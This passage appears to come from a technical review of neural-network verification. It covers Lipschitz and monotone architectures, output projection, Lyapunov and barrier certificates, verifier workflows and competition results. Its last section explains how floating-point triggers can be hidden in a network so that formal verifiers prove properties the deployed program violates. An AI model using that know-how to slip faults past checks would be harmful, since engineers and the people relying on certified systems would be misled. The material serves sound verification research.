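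Not every 1-Lipschitz network keeps its bound after an arbitrary update. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a penalty in the training loss keeps the weights only close to orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) stores W directly and uses a special optimiser that keeps it orthogonal at every step. Anyone who updates such a network after release has to use that optimiser too, since an ordinary gradient step would break the bound. Lai and colleagues' layer keeps the bound with any optimiser, provided it updates V. Releasing only the computed W makes the network faster to run, but retraining W directly would lose the guarantee.

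Some formulas also produce layers that are only approximately orthogonal in practice. Lai and colleagues found that LOT, an older layer, could fail to become orthogonal from ordinary random starting weights because its iterative method did not converge. Engineers can use *Orthogonium* (2026), a library of 1-Lipschitz layers with unit tests, instead of writing their own.

### From a gap between logits to a radius

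Suppose a 1-Lipschitz classifier gives class A the highest logit and class B the second highest, with a gap of 0.8. If the input moves by a distance r, the vector of logits moves by at most r. The shortest move that closes the gap lowers A by 0.4 and raises B by 0.4, a distance of √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57. So no input closer than 0.57 can change the label. In general,

certified radius = (top logit − second logit) / (√2·L).

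Both logits come from one forward pass, so computing the certificate along with the answer takes almost no extra time. The branching verifiers in the previous section had a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

A large gap is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a gap of 10.2, yet a change of about 0.07 is enough to close it. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. If a 1-Lipschitz network has tiny gaps, its certificates are valid but their radii are too small to be useful. Training methods therefore often subtract a fixed amount, such as √2 times the target radius, from the correct logit, so that the loss is low only when that logit exceeds the others by at least that amount.

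The activation function also matters. ReLU turns all negative values into zero, which discards differences between inputs and makes the gap harder to preserve. Many Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts the values within each pair of neurons and so keeps them all.

The formula assumes exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests how much rounding matters. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. He then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. Biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant, and test accuracy barely changed, but rounding errors grew about a millionfold. For 24 of the 9,549 test images certified at a radius of 0.3, he found an image within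 that radius that the network labelled differently. Rounding therefore matters mainly if an attacker can supply an update. Murray's certifier adds a bound on the rounding error and still takes only milliseconds per image.

### Results under the L2 norm

The table gives results from 2025 and 2026 for BRONet, which is Lai and colleagues' network, and for LipNeXt. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last two columns show certified accuracy at two L2 radii.

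| Network | Data | Test accuracy | Radius 36/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 and artificial images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 and artificial images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

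These figures are higher than the 64 per cent that MTL-IBP certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but they are not directly comparable, because that radius is in the maximum norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. The maximum norm allows a box of images around the original and the L2 norm allows a ball, and here neither contains the other. The ball of radius 36/255 includes images in which a single value changes by 36/255, far more than the box allows. The box includes images in which all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 2/255, which puts them at an L2 distance of √3072 × 2/255, or about 111/255, from the original.

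A ball of radius 111/255 would cover the whole box. At the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, BRONet certifies 42.5 per cent of images without artificial data, so its L2 certificates can prove at most that share robust in the box, well below MTL-IBP's result. When Lai and colleagues attacked BRONet under the maximum norm at 8/255, it classified only 21.0 per cent of the images correctly, while IBP certifies about 35 per cent at that radius. Engineers should therefore choose the norm that matches the disturbances they expect before they compare methods.

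A Lipschitz network can also target the maximum norm directly. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the radius for a general norm. For the maximum norm, L must bound changes measured in that norm, and 2 replaces √2 because both logits can change by the full amount at once. SortNet, from the previous section, is one such network.

The guarantee still lowers accuracy. Without artificial images, LipNeXt reached 85.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, about six points less than the smaller CTBENCH network reached with ordinary training. Artificial images closed that gap, but certified accuracy rises slowly with more data. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds about five points. The certificates are also conservative, because one constant has to cover all inputs. Lai and colleagues certified 40.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for a medium-sized BRONet at 108/255,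 while 62.6 per cent withstood their attacks.

Training also takes more computation. In the widest networks that Lai and colleagues compared on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, LOT took almost five times as long per epoch as their own layer. On ImageNet, the LipNeXt network in the table has about two billion parameters and BRONet has 86 million, though a LipNeXt network with one billion also beat BRONet. If the weights are fixed after training, the extra work of computing orthogonal matrices largely ends there, but a system that keeps learning must repeat it at every update.

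### Networks whose output only rises

A function is monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. Reversing the sign of the input gives a function whose output never rises when the input does. Such a function would suit the patient monitor discussed earlier, where a lower blood oxygen reading should never switch off an alarm.

The classic construction uses only non-negative weights and activation functions that never fall. With ReLU, this allows too few functions. ReLU bends only upwards, and so does every non-negative combination of ReLUs, so the output can rise ever more steeply but can never level off. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, avoid both the restriction on the weights and this limitation. They split the weights W into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻ and compute

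W⁺·ReLU(x) + W⁻·ReLU(−x) + b.

With a single weight of 2 and b = 0, the output is 0 for negative x and 2x for positive x. If an update changes the weight to −2, the output becomes 2x for negative x and 0 for positive x, which still never decreases as x increases. Sartor and colleagues proved that networks with at least four such layers can approximate any monotone function. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) gives another construction that uses non-negative weights, maxima and minima.

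Sartor and colleagues compared their network with other monotone models on five data sets. On a heart disease task with 13 features, two of them monotone, it reached 94 per cent accuracy, while the other neural networks ranged from 75 to 90 per cent. On a loan default task, it tied with the best alternative at 65.4 per cent. The construction competes well with other monotone models, but the comparisons included no unconstrained model, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring monotonicity.

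Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start from a Lipschitz network and let engineers choose which inputs should be monotone. They limit the slope of a network g in every input to between −λ and λ, then add λ times each chosen input:

f(x) = g(x) + λ·(sum of the chosen inputs).

The slope of f in each chosen input is then between 0 and 2λ. With λ = 1, for example, a slope of −0.7 in g becomes 0.3 in f. The method also limits how much small measurement errors can change the output of f.

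Nolte and colleagues developed it for LHCb, an experiment at CERN that must decide in real time which particle collisions to keep. The physicists want to keep unusual collisions, including kinds that no training set contains, so they required the score to rise with features such as a particle's momentum. According to *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (2023), these networks replaced the decision trees LHCb had used to select heavy-flavour particles.

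Monotonicity also makes some specifications easy to check. If a network is monotonically increasing in all its inputs, its largest output over a box of inputs occurs where every input is highest. One forward pass at that point shows whether the output stays below a limit throughout the box, so engineers can repeat the check after every update.

### Output layers that stay inside an allowed set

Engineers can enforce a limit on the output itself by adding a final layer that replaces any forbidden output with the nearest allowed one, a method called projection. In the motor example, the layer returns min(y, 4.2), so the limit holds for every w. With w = 2.2 and x = 1, the earlier layers give 4.3 and the motor receives 4.2.

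With several outputs, projection may have to change more than one of them. Suppose a network controls two motors whose commands may add up to at most 6, and its raw outputs are 4 and 3. The total is 1 too high, so the nearest allowed pair is 3.5 and 2.5. For any single linear limit a·y ≤ b, the formula is

projected output = y − a·max(0, a·y − b)/‖a‖².

The limit may depend on the input, for example when a cold motor tolerates more than a warm one. *HardNet* (2024) describes a layer that enforces input-dependent linear limits and proves that networks with this layer can still approximate any function that respects the limits. *Pinet* (2025) projects onto a wider class of convex sets. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Projection onto a fixed convex set never moves two outputs further apart, so it can follow a Lipschitz network without raising the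 network's Lipschitz constant.

Nonlinear constraints are harder to handle, and *ENFORCE* (2025) names only two earlier methods for those that involve both input and output. Some layers search for an allowed output step by step but stop early to save time, so the output may lie slightly outside the allowed set and the guarantee no longer holds exactly. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) mentions such a truncated correction in its comparison of constraint layers.

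The projection layer takes part in training, unlike a run-time filter outside the network, so the other layers can adapt to it. But it can also block learning on some examples. If the raw output is 5 and the right command is 3.9, the layer returns 4.2. A slightly lower raw output would still give 4.2, so the gradient is zero.

### What an update leaves intact

These designs give structural guarantees, which hold for every setting of the weights. A certified radius is an input-specific guarantee, because it also depends on what the current weights compute for a particular input.

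| Guarantee | After an update |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of at most 1 | Still holds |
| Output never falls when a chosen input rises | Still holds |
| Output stays in the allowed set | Still holds |
| Certified radius at one input | Needs one new forward pass |
| Certified accuracy on a test set | Needs one new forward pass per test input |

If an update shrinks the gap on an image from 0.8 to 0.3, the network is still 1-Lipschitz, but the certified radius falls from 0.57 to 0.21. If the two logits swap places, the network gives the image a new label, perhaps a wrong one, and the formula gives a valid radius for that label. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change when the input changes, not when the weights change, so bounding the effect of an update requires a separate proof that covers a set of weights.

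A structural bound still greatly reduces the computation needed for rechecking. The certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) first computes Lipschitz bounds for the network, then uses them to check each output. The bounds have to be recomputed after every update unless the architecture fixes them. With a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1, only the check of each output remains, and a deployed system can attach a current robustness radius to every answer.

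### Properties that cannot be built in

These architectures can guarantee only a few properties, and only for some types of network. Most language models are transformers, which rely on an operation called attention. Brau and colleagues point out that attention has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope can grow without limit as the input grows. Researchers have built substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of image networks without attention.

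Structural guarantees may also fail to cover the properties engineers care about. The controller in the earlier stability example sets u = −2.5x, capped at 4.2 in either direction. It is 2.5-Lipschitz, its command never rises as the error rises, and its output always stays within the limits, yet the machine never settles. With u = −1.5x and the same cap, the machine would settle, because the error would halve and change sign at each step once it was small enough for the cap not to apply. The controller's form alone doesn't show whether the machine will settle, because the right limit on the controller's slope depends on how the machine responds.

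## Training a controller together with its stability proof

A stability proof has to cover the controller and its machine together, since no limit on the controller alone guarantees that the machine will settle. If f(x, u) is the state that follows x under the command u, and a network π chooses the command, then each step moves the system from x to g(x) = f(x, π(x)). Because a verifier can't follow every trajectory forever, engineers look for a function of the state that changes in a known direction at every step. An inequality about one step then covers all future steps. Researchers now often train this function together with the controller.

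### A quantity that falls at every step

A Lyapunov function V behaves like energy. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. In their α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues write the last condition as

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

with a constant κ between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value at each step, so the machine approaches the goal. The starting states from which it does so form the region of attraction.

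In a simple example, a machine's error x grows by half at each step unless the controller corrects it, as a tilting pole tips further. The next error is 1.5x + u, where u is the controller's correction. The controller chooses u = −x, capped at 4.2 in either direction. The example uses V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1.

- If |x| is at most 4.2, the next error is 0.5x, so V halves.
- If x is above 4.2, the controller has reached its cap and the next error is 1.5x − 4.2. This is at most 0.9x as long as x is at most 7.

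Negative errors behave symmetrically, so the machine settles from any error smaller than 7 in either direction. Starting at 6.5, for example, the error falls to 5.55, then 4.125, then 2.06. The true region of attraction extends to 8.4, where the strongest command just cancels the error's growth. From 9, the error rises to 9.3 and keeps growing.

### A condition for the verifier

Verifiers work on boxes, but the region of attraction is usually not a box and nobody knows it beforehand. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore choose a box X and a threshold ρ, and ask the verifier to prove for every x in X that

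either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) lies in X.

The states in X with V below ρ form the proved region. From any state in this region, the machine moves to a state that is still in the box and has a smaller V, so it never leaves the region. In the example, the condition holds for X = [−10, 10] and ρ = 7. Older methods required V to fall throughout the box, but here V does not fall at x = 9. For a quadrotor with six state variables, Yang and colleagues found that attacks always exposed violations of the older condition, so training could not succeed.

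The other two requirements on V can be built into its architecture. One of Yang and colleagues' choices is

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where x* is the goal, φ is a network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. Whatever the weights are, this V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses other architectures with the same property, and then enlarges the proved region without retraining.

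Mistakes in setting up the problem can invalidate a proof. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier verification of a model aircraft had skipped part of the box, and training no longer worked once they corrected this. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that two other methods did not constrain the controller's command at the goal. The machine would not have stayed there, so the claimed guarantees were unsound.

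### Staying out of a forbidden set

Sometimes a machine only has to avoid certain states and need not settle anywhere. A barrier function B, also called a barrier certificate, can prove this. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, give three conditions for it:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
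- B(x) > 0 for every forbidden state.
- B(g(x)) ≤ λ·B(x) for every state that is not forbidden, with a constant λ from 0 to 1.

B is at most zero at the start and the third condition keeps it there, so the machine never reaches a forbidden state.

For example, suppose a different machine from the tilting one has next error x + u, and its controller sets u = −2.5x, capped at 4.2 in either direction. Any small error changes sign and grows by half at each step, so this machine has no Lyapunov function. But B(x) = |x| − 2.52 proves that an error starting at 1 or less never exceeds 3. With λ = 0, the third condition requires only that the next error be at most 2.52 in size whenever the current one is at most 3. For errors up to 1.68, the next error is −1.5x, which is at most 2.52 in size. For errors from 1.68 to 3, the controller is at its cap, and the next error is between −2.52 and −1.2.

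### Training on counterexamples

The usual way to train V and the controller together is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) traces it to the automatic writing of software, where a learner proposes a program and a verifier tries to refute it. Yang and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. A gradient-based attack searches the box for states that violate the condition.
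2. These states join a training set that also contains earlier counterexamples.
3. Gradient descent changes the controller and V to reduce the violations on this set. Extra terms in the loss favour a larger region and smaller weights.
4. The process repeats, while the box gradually grows to its full size.

After training, α,β-CROWN checks the condition and searches for the largest ρ for which it can prove the condition holds. Earlier researchers used a much slower complete solver for the search in step 1.

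*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) explains that the loop may never end, because there are uncountably many candidate functions and the learner can keep proposing new ones. A poor starting point can also make the loop fail in practice. In Li and colleagues' experiments, counterexample training alone never produced a working controller for a cart balancing a pole. When they added an earlier stage that estimates the region of attraction from states inside and outside it, every run on the cart ended in a formal proof. The earlier stage alone made every simulated trajectory converge, but no run passed formal verification.

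A network with no counterexamples left may still be hard to verify. Suppose the controller for the tilting machine is u = −kx, with the same cap, and training starts at k = 0.4. The error then grows by 10 per cent at each step, so the attack finds violations and training raises k. At k = 0.6, the next error is exactly 0.9x, so the violations disappear and training can stop. The condition holds for all errors up to 7, but with no margin.

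Suppose also that a verifier compares the largest next error in a range with the smallest value of 0.9V there. For x between 3 and 4, the largest next error is 3.6 and the smallest value of 0.9V is 2.7, so the verifier can't conclude anything. Each halving of the range also halves the gap, so the gap never reaches zero. With k = 1, the largest next error is 2, which is below 2.7, so the verifier finishes immediately. Linear bounds would avoid the problem in this small example, but they leave other gaps in larger networks.

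### Training on whole regions

Certified training uses regions instead of individual states. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a training set of small boxes that together cover X. Bound propagation gives an upper bound on the violation in each box, and the loss is the sum of the positive bounds.

In the example with k = 0.6, the range from 3 to 4 contributes 3.6 − 2.7 = 0.9 to the loss. Gradient descent can remove this contribution by raising k to 0.825. If the range is first cut in half, k only has to reach about 0.73. Splitting therefore allows a wider choice of controllers but creates more regions to process.

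After each pass through the data, Shi and colleagues split every box whose bound is still positive. They try a cut along each state variable, choose the one that gives the lowest loss, and put both halves back into the training set. Difficult parts of the state space therefore get the smallest boxes. If a later change in the weights makes a box fail after it had passed, the method splits it again.

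The loss also needs a term that keeps the proved region large. Otherwise training could push V above ρ almost everywhere, and the condition would hold only because hardly any states remained to check. Shi and colleagues draw random states and add a penalty if too few of them have V below ρ.

For the six-variable quadrotor, the training set grew from 46,336 boxes to 29 million. At the end of training, the bounds proved the condition on 95.6 per cent of them. α,β-CROWN then split the remaining boxes further until it had proved the condition on all of them.

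*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate verification step. The method trains a barrier function B for a system whose behaviour is already fixed, using a loss built from sound bounds on all three barrier conditions. If the loss reaches zero, the conditions are proved. In the paper's continuous-time setting, the third condition is that B falls wherever it equals zero. The set of states where B equals zero changes whenever the weights change, so the method has to enclose it again at every training step.

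### How large the proved regions are

Shi and colleagues compared their method with Yang and colleagues' counterexample training. The quadrotor in their tests moves in a vertical plane, and its six state variables are two coordinates, a tilt angle and their rates of change. In the lidar version, the controller receives only distance readings, and another network estimates the state. Region sizes are volumes in the state space, so they can be compared only within a row.

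| System (state variables) | Counterexamples: proof time | Region | Certified training: proof time | Starting from training boxes | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque (2) | 33 s | 239 | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Path-following vehicle, large torque (2) | 39 s | 18.3 | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only (4) | 94 s | 6.26 | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Quadrotor (6) | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 144 s | 49 s | 54.4 |
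| Quadrotor, lidar only (8) | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Certified training did better on both measures in every row, provided the verifier started from the training boxes. The times for counterexample training are those Yang and colleagues published, so different hardware may explain part of the gap in times.

Li and colleagues' tutorial gives a smaller speed-up for the quadrotor, where the certified-trained model was 5 times faster to verify than the counterexample-trained one. The abstract of the first version of Shi and colleagues' paper, from November 2024, gives the same figure. The version published in 2026 reports a speed-up of about 27-fold without the training boxes and 80-fold with them.

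The quadrotor's region is 16 times larger by volume, but only about 1.6 times wider in each of its six dimensions. It fills about 1 per cent of the box, compared with 88 per cent for the pendulum. The controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer.

Certified training also shifts much of the work from proof to training. On the six-variable quadrotor, it took 1.5 hours, compared with 8 minutes for counterexample training, so training and verification together took slightly longer. With lidar, the total fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours. The total matters more than verification time alone to an engineer who retrains before every proof.

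Proofs are harder in continuous time because the verifier must bound V's rate of change, which involves the network's derivatives. In the two-stage experiments, α,β-CROWN took about 4 seconds for each two-variable system but 21 hours for the four-variable cart. For the six-variable quadrotor, it took 58 hours to prove that trajectories never leave a region, and it did not prove that they settle. Li and colleagues could test a twelve-variable quadrotor only by simulation. All one million simulated trajectories converged, but attacks often still found violations of the Lyapunov condition.

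Other certificates may scale better. *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis* reports training a controller for a ten-variable quadrotor in under ten minutes, together with a verified region in which trajectories move closer together.

### When the machine or the controller changes

All these proofs concern a mathematical model of the machine. In Shi and colleagues' model, the quadrotor has a mass of 0.486 kg, time advances in steps of a hundredth of a second, and there is no wind. If a load adds a tenth to the quadrotor's mass, the thrust that held it at the goal no longer balances its weight, and it sinks. The goal is then no longer a resting point, so the old proof does not cover the loaded machine.

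The tilting machine has the same problem. If its error grows by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.5, an error of 6.5 becomes 6.85, then 7.45, then 8.46, and the machine never recovers. The old proof covered a starting error of 6.5, but only for a factor of 1.5.

Changing the controller changes g, and therefore the inequality that the verifier proved. With the original machine, an update that lowers k from 1 to 0.4 makes every error grow. After an update to 0.8, V(x) = |x| still works, so engineers could keep V, but they can't know this until they verify the new controller against it. If the weights change at every step, V also has to account for the learning rule.

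Engineers can allow for some uncertainty about the machine in advance. Suppose an unknown push w changes each new state. Li and colleagues then require

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) measures the push and never exceeds ν. If ν/κ is at most ρ, the machine stays in the proved region, though it may not settle at the goal. In the example, κ is 0.1 and ρ is 7, so pushes of up to 0.7 are safe. This also covers a growth factor of 1.6, because the extra 0.1x is less than 0.7 throughout the region, but it does not cover 1.7. The condition has to hold for every allowed push, which makes both training and verification much more demanding, as *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

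A new obstacle can also invalidate a barrier proof, even if the machine and controller haven't changed, because it adds forbidden states. Lv and colleagues repair such proofs locally. They draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and barrier function outside it. Inside, they first try changing only the last layer of an existing barrier function, which they can do by solving a linear program. If that fails, they adjust the controller too, and as a last resort they retrain both inside the box. They then check that the old and new barrier functions fit together wherever trajectories cross the edge of the box.

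The repair worked for all five obstacles on each of four small systems, while full retraining usually did not succeed within the two-hour limit. In the only three cases where full retraining succeeded, the repair was 3.5 to 26 times faster, with an average of 17.3. After five obstacles, the controllers' average reward had fallen by 16.2 per cent. The repaired proof still relies on the same model of the machine and on sensors that locate the obstacle correctly.

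## Checking the network that is actually deployed

The conclusions engineers can draw from a verification run depend on how they organise it and how they count unresolved cases. The proof may also not apply to the deployed network, because it rounds its calculations and may store its weights in a less precise format.

### The order of work

Engineers first fix what the proof is about: the file of weights they will release, any preprocessing of the inputs, the specification and a time limit. Then they run the cheapest steps first:

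1. Run the network on each original input. If the label is already wrong, there is nothing to prove.
2. Attack the remaining inputs, and confirm each counterexample by running the deployed program on it.
3. Compute bounds without branching. CROWN is the usual start, followed by α-CROWN, which tightens the bounds by adjusting the slope α of each unstable neuron's lower line.
4. Run branch and bound on whatever is left, with the same time limit for every input.
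5. Record each undecided input, the best bound reached and the time spent.

The attack comes early because a single counterexample settles a question on which branch and bound might use its whole time limit. One entry in the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, performs only steps 2 and 3, so its results indicate how much those steps can settle with little computation. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The two steps may do better on an engineer's own network, because several benchmarks leave out questions that CROWN can settle immediately.

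If a verifier returns "unknown" for an input, the property has not been proved for that input. Engineers can give the verifier more time, try another one or try to prove the property for a smaller radius. If the specification has to hold without exception, like the limit on the motor command, a single "unknown" is enough to hold back the release.

### Reading the result

Suppose engineers check local robustness on 100 test inputs and get these results:

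| Outcome | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Wrong label on the original input | 6 |
| Counterexample from the attack | 20 |
| Proof from bounds alone | 45 |
| Proof from branch and bound | 17 |
| Counterexample from branch and bound | 4 |
| Undecided at the time limit | 8 |

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly throughout the allowed neighbourhood. The 62 proofs give a lower bound of 62 per cent, which is the certified accuracy. The upper bound is 70 per cent, which would be the robust accuracy if all eight undecided inputs were robust. The attack alone would have given an estimate of 74 per cent, because it missed four counterexamples.

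Dropping the undecided inputs from the count would give 62 out of 92, or 67 per cent. This would be misleading because it assumes that the hardest cases turn out like the others.

A network with lower certified accuracy may still be more robust if more of its images are undecided. Ladner and colleagues give results for two CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 2/255, one a wider version of the other. The narrower network has a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent, with 6.58 per cent of images undecided, so its robust accuracy is between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent. The wider one has a certified accuracy of 60.28 per cent, with 14.33 per cent undecided, so its robust accuracy is between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, the wider network could be more robust even though it is harder to prove robust.

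These ranges apply only to the images in the test set. With just 100 inputs, the share among future inputs could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, so spending days on the last eight cases would add little compared with testing more inputs.

### How far verifiers reach

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 there were eleven teams and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, on a machine with one graphics processor. The table shows its results on some of these benchmarks:

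| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power grid, with sines and cosines | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
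| VGG16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's parameter count does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The transformers contain attention, which is harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excludes the easiest proofs and almost all questions with known counterexamples, so 62 per cent is not the share of questions about randomly chosen images that a verifier would settle.

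*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extended an existing verifier to graph networks, video classifiers and networks with uncertain weights. The video result is still modest. The tool proved the classifier robust on seven of ten clips, each with four small frames showing handwritten digits.

NNV3 also has a statistical mode for networks that are too large to verify with a proof. It runs the network on thousands of sampled inputs and builds a set that should contain almost all outputs. For an object detector, this took 9,230 samples and about two minutes per property. The method guarantees, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of giving an output in the set. One input in a thousand may still give an output outside the set, and an attacker could search for those inputs.

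Standard tools keep all the weights and all the coefficients of their linear bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split both across two processors, which cut peak memory on a very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But their method has to use plain intervals for some hidden neurons. This moved the bounds by more than 700 on the deepest network they tested, though it made no real difference on the shallowest.

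Their other method splits only the stored weights across processors and reassembles each layer when it is needed. It produced identical bounds and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. It saved no memory in branch and bound, because the test network's weights took up only 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Complete verification will therefore benefit from more processors only once someone finds a way to split the slopes too.

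### Language models are far out of reach

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition.

Researchers can prove narrow statements about parts of much smaller models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers queries about attention heads in the first two layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. In the second layer, at a perturbation of 0.001, its method certified 47.9 per cent of one kind of query, while CROWN certified 0.2 per cent. These proofs are about individual layers, not the text the model writes. Verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains before applying an incomplete verifier to language models.

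The number of possible inputs is a further obstacle. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every sequence. A verifier that analyses the weights can cover many inputs at once, but only if they form a set with a compact description, such as all the sentences that follow a given grammar.

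The competition's language benchmark avoids the problem by verifying only a small part of the system. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list, for example as a request for medical advice. The verifier checks boxes, each containing the lists for a sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions, but the proofs don't guarantee that the list for a new paraphrase will fall inside the box.

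### Why the running network differs from the proved one

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point format, with a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Just above 2^24, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even whole numbers, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. The result of a sum then depends on the format and on the order:

| Calculation, from left to right | 32-bit | 64-bit |
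|---|---|---|
| 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 | 0 | 1 |
| 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 | 1 | 1 |

Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On some systems, the order also varies from run to run.

Someone could use this to hide a fault in the motor network by adding 2(1 − d) to the output y, where d is the result of the first calculation. In exact arithmetic d is 1, so the output doesn't change and never exceeds 3. A verifier that works in 64-bit arithmetic also gets d = 1 and proves that the output stays within the limit of 4.2. On a 32-bit controller d is 0, so every output is 2 higher and lies between 4.5 and 5, above the limit.

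In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built triggers like this into a digit classifier that was 98.11 per cent accurate. When a trigger fired, accuracy dropped to 0.11 per cent. One kind of trigger reacted to the number format. Three others reacted to the order of summation, and the researchers ran those three in eight deployments that differed in software library, processor and batch size.

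They then checked the networks with eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (in three configurations), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A verifier passed if it certified none of 100 test images.

| Trigger | Deployments in which it fired | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | The format it targeted | 10 of 10 |
| Summation order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
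| Summation order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Summation order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In one library on a graphics processor, the easy trigger fired for single images but not for batches of ten, so a test that used only batches of ten would have missed it.

The hardest trigger shows why careful rounding inside a verifier isn't enough. It adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it again, which gives 512. If the huge number comes first, each 1 disappears in rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that adds in the first order and rounds its bounds outwards gets a range around 512, which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that another machine might compute. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed program. None of the eight verifiers was practically sound.

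They sabotaged these networks, so the table doesn't show how often an ordinary network violates what was proved about it. As with the network that Murray altered, the danger is mainly to systems that accept updates from outside.

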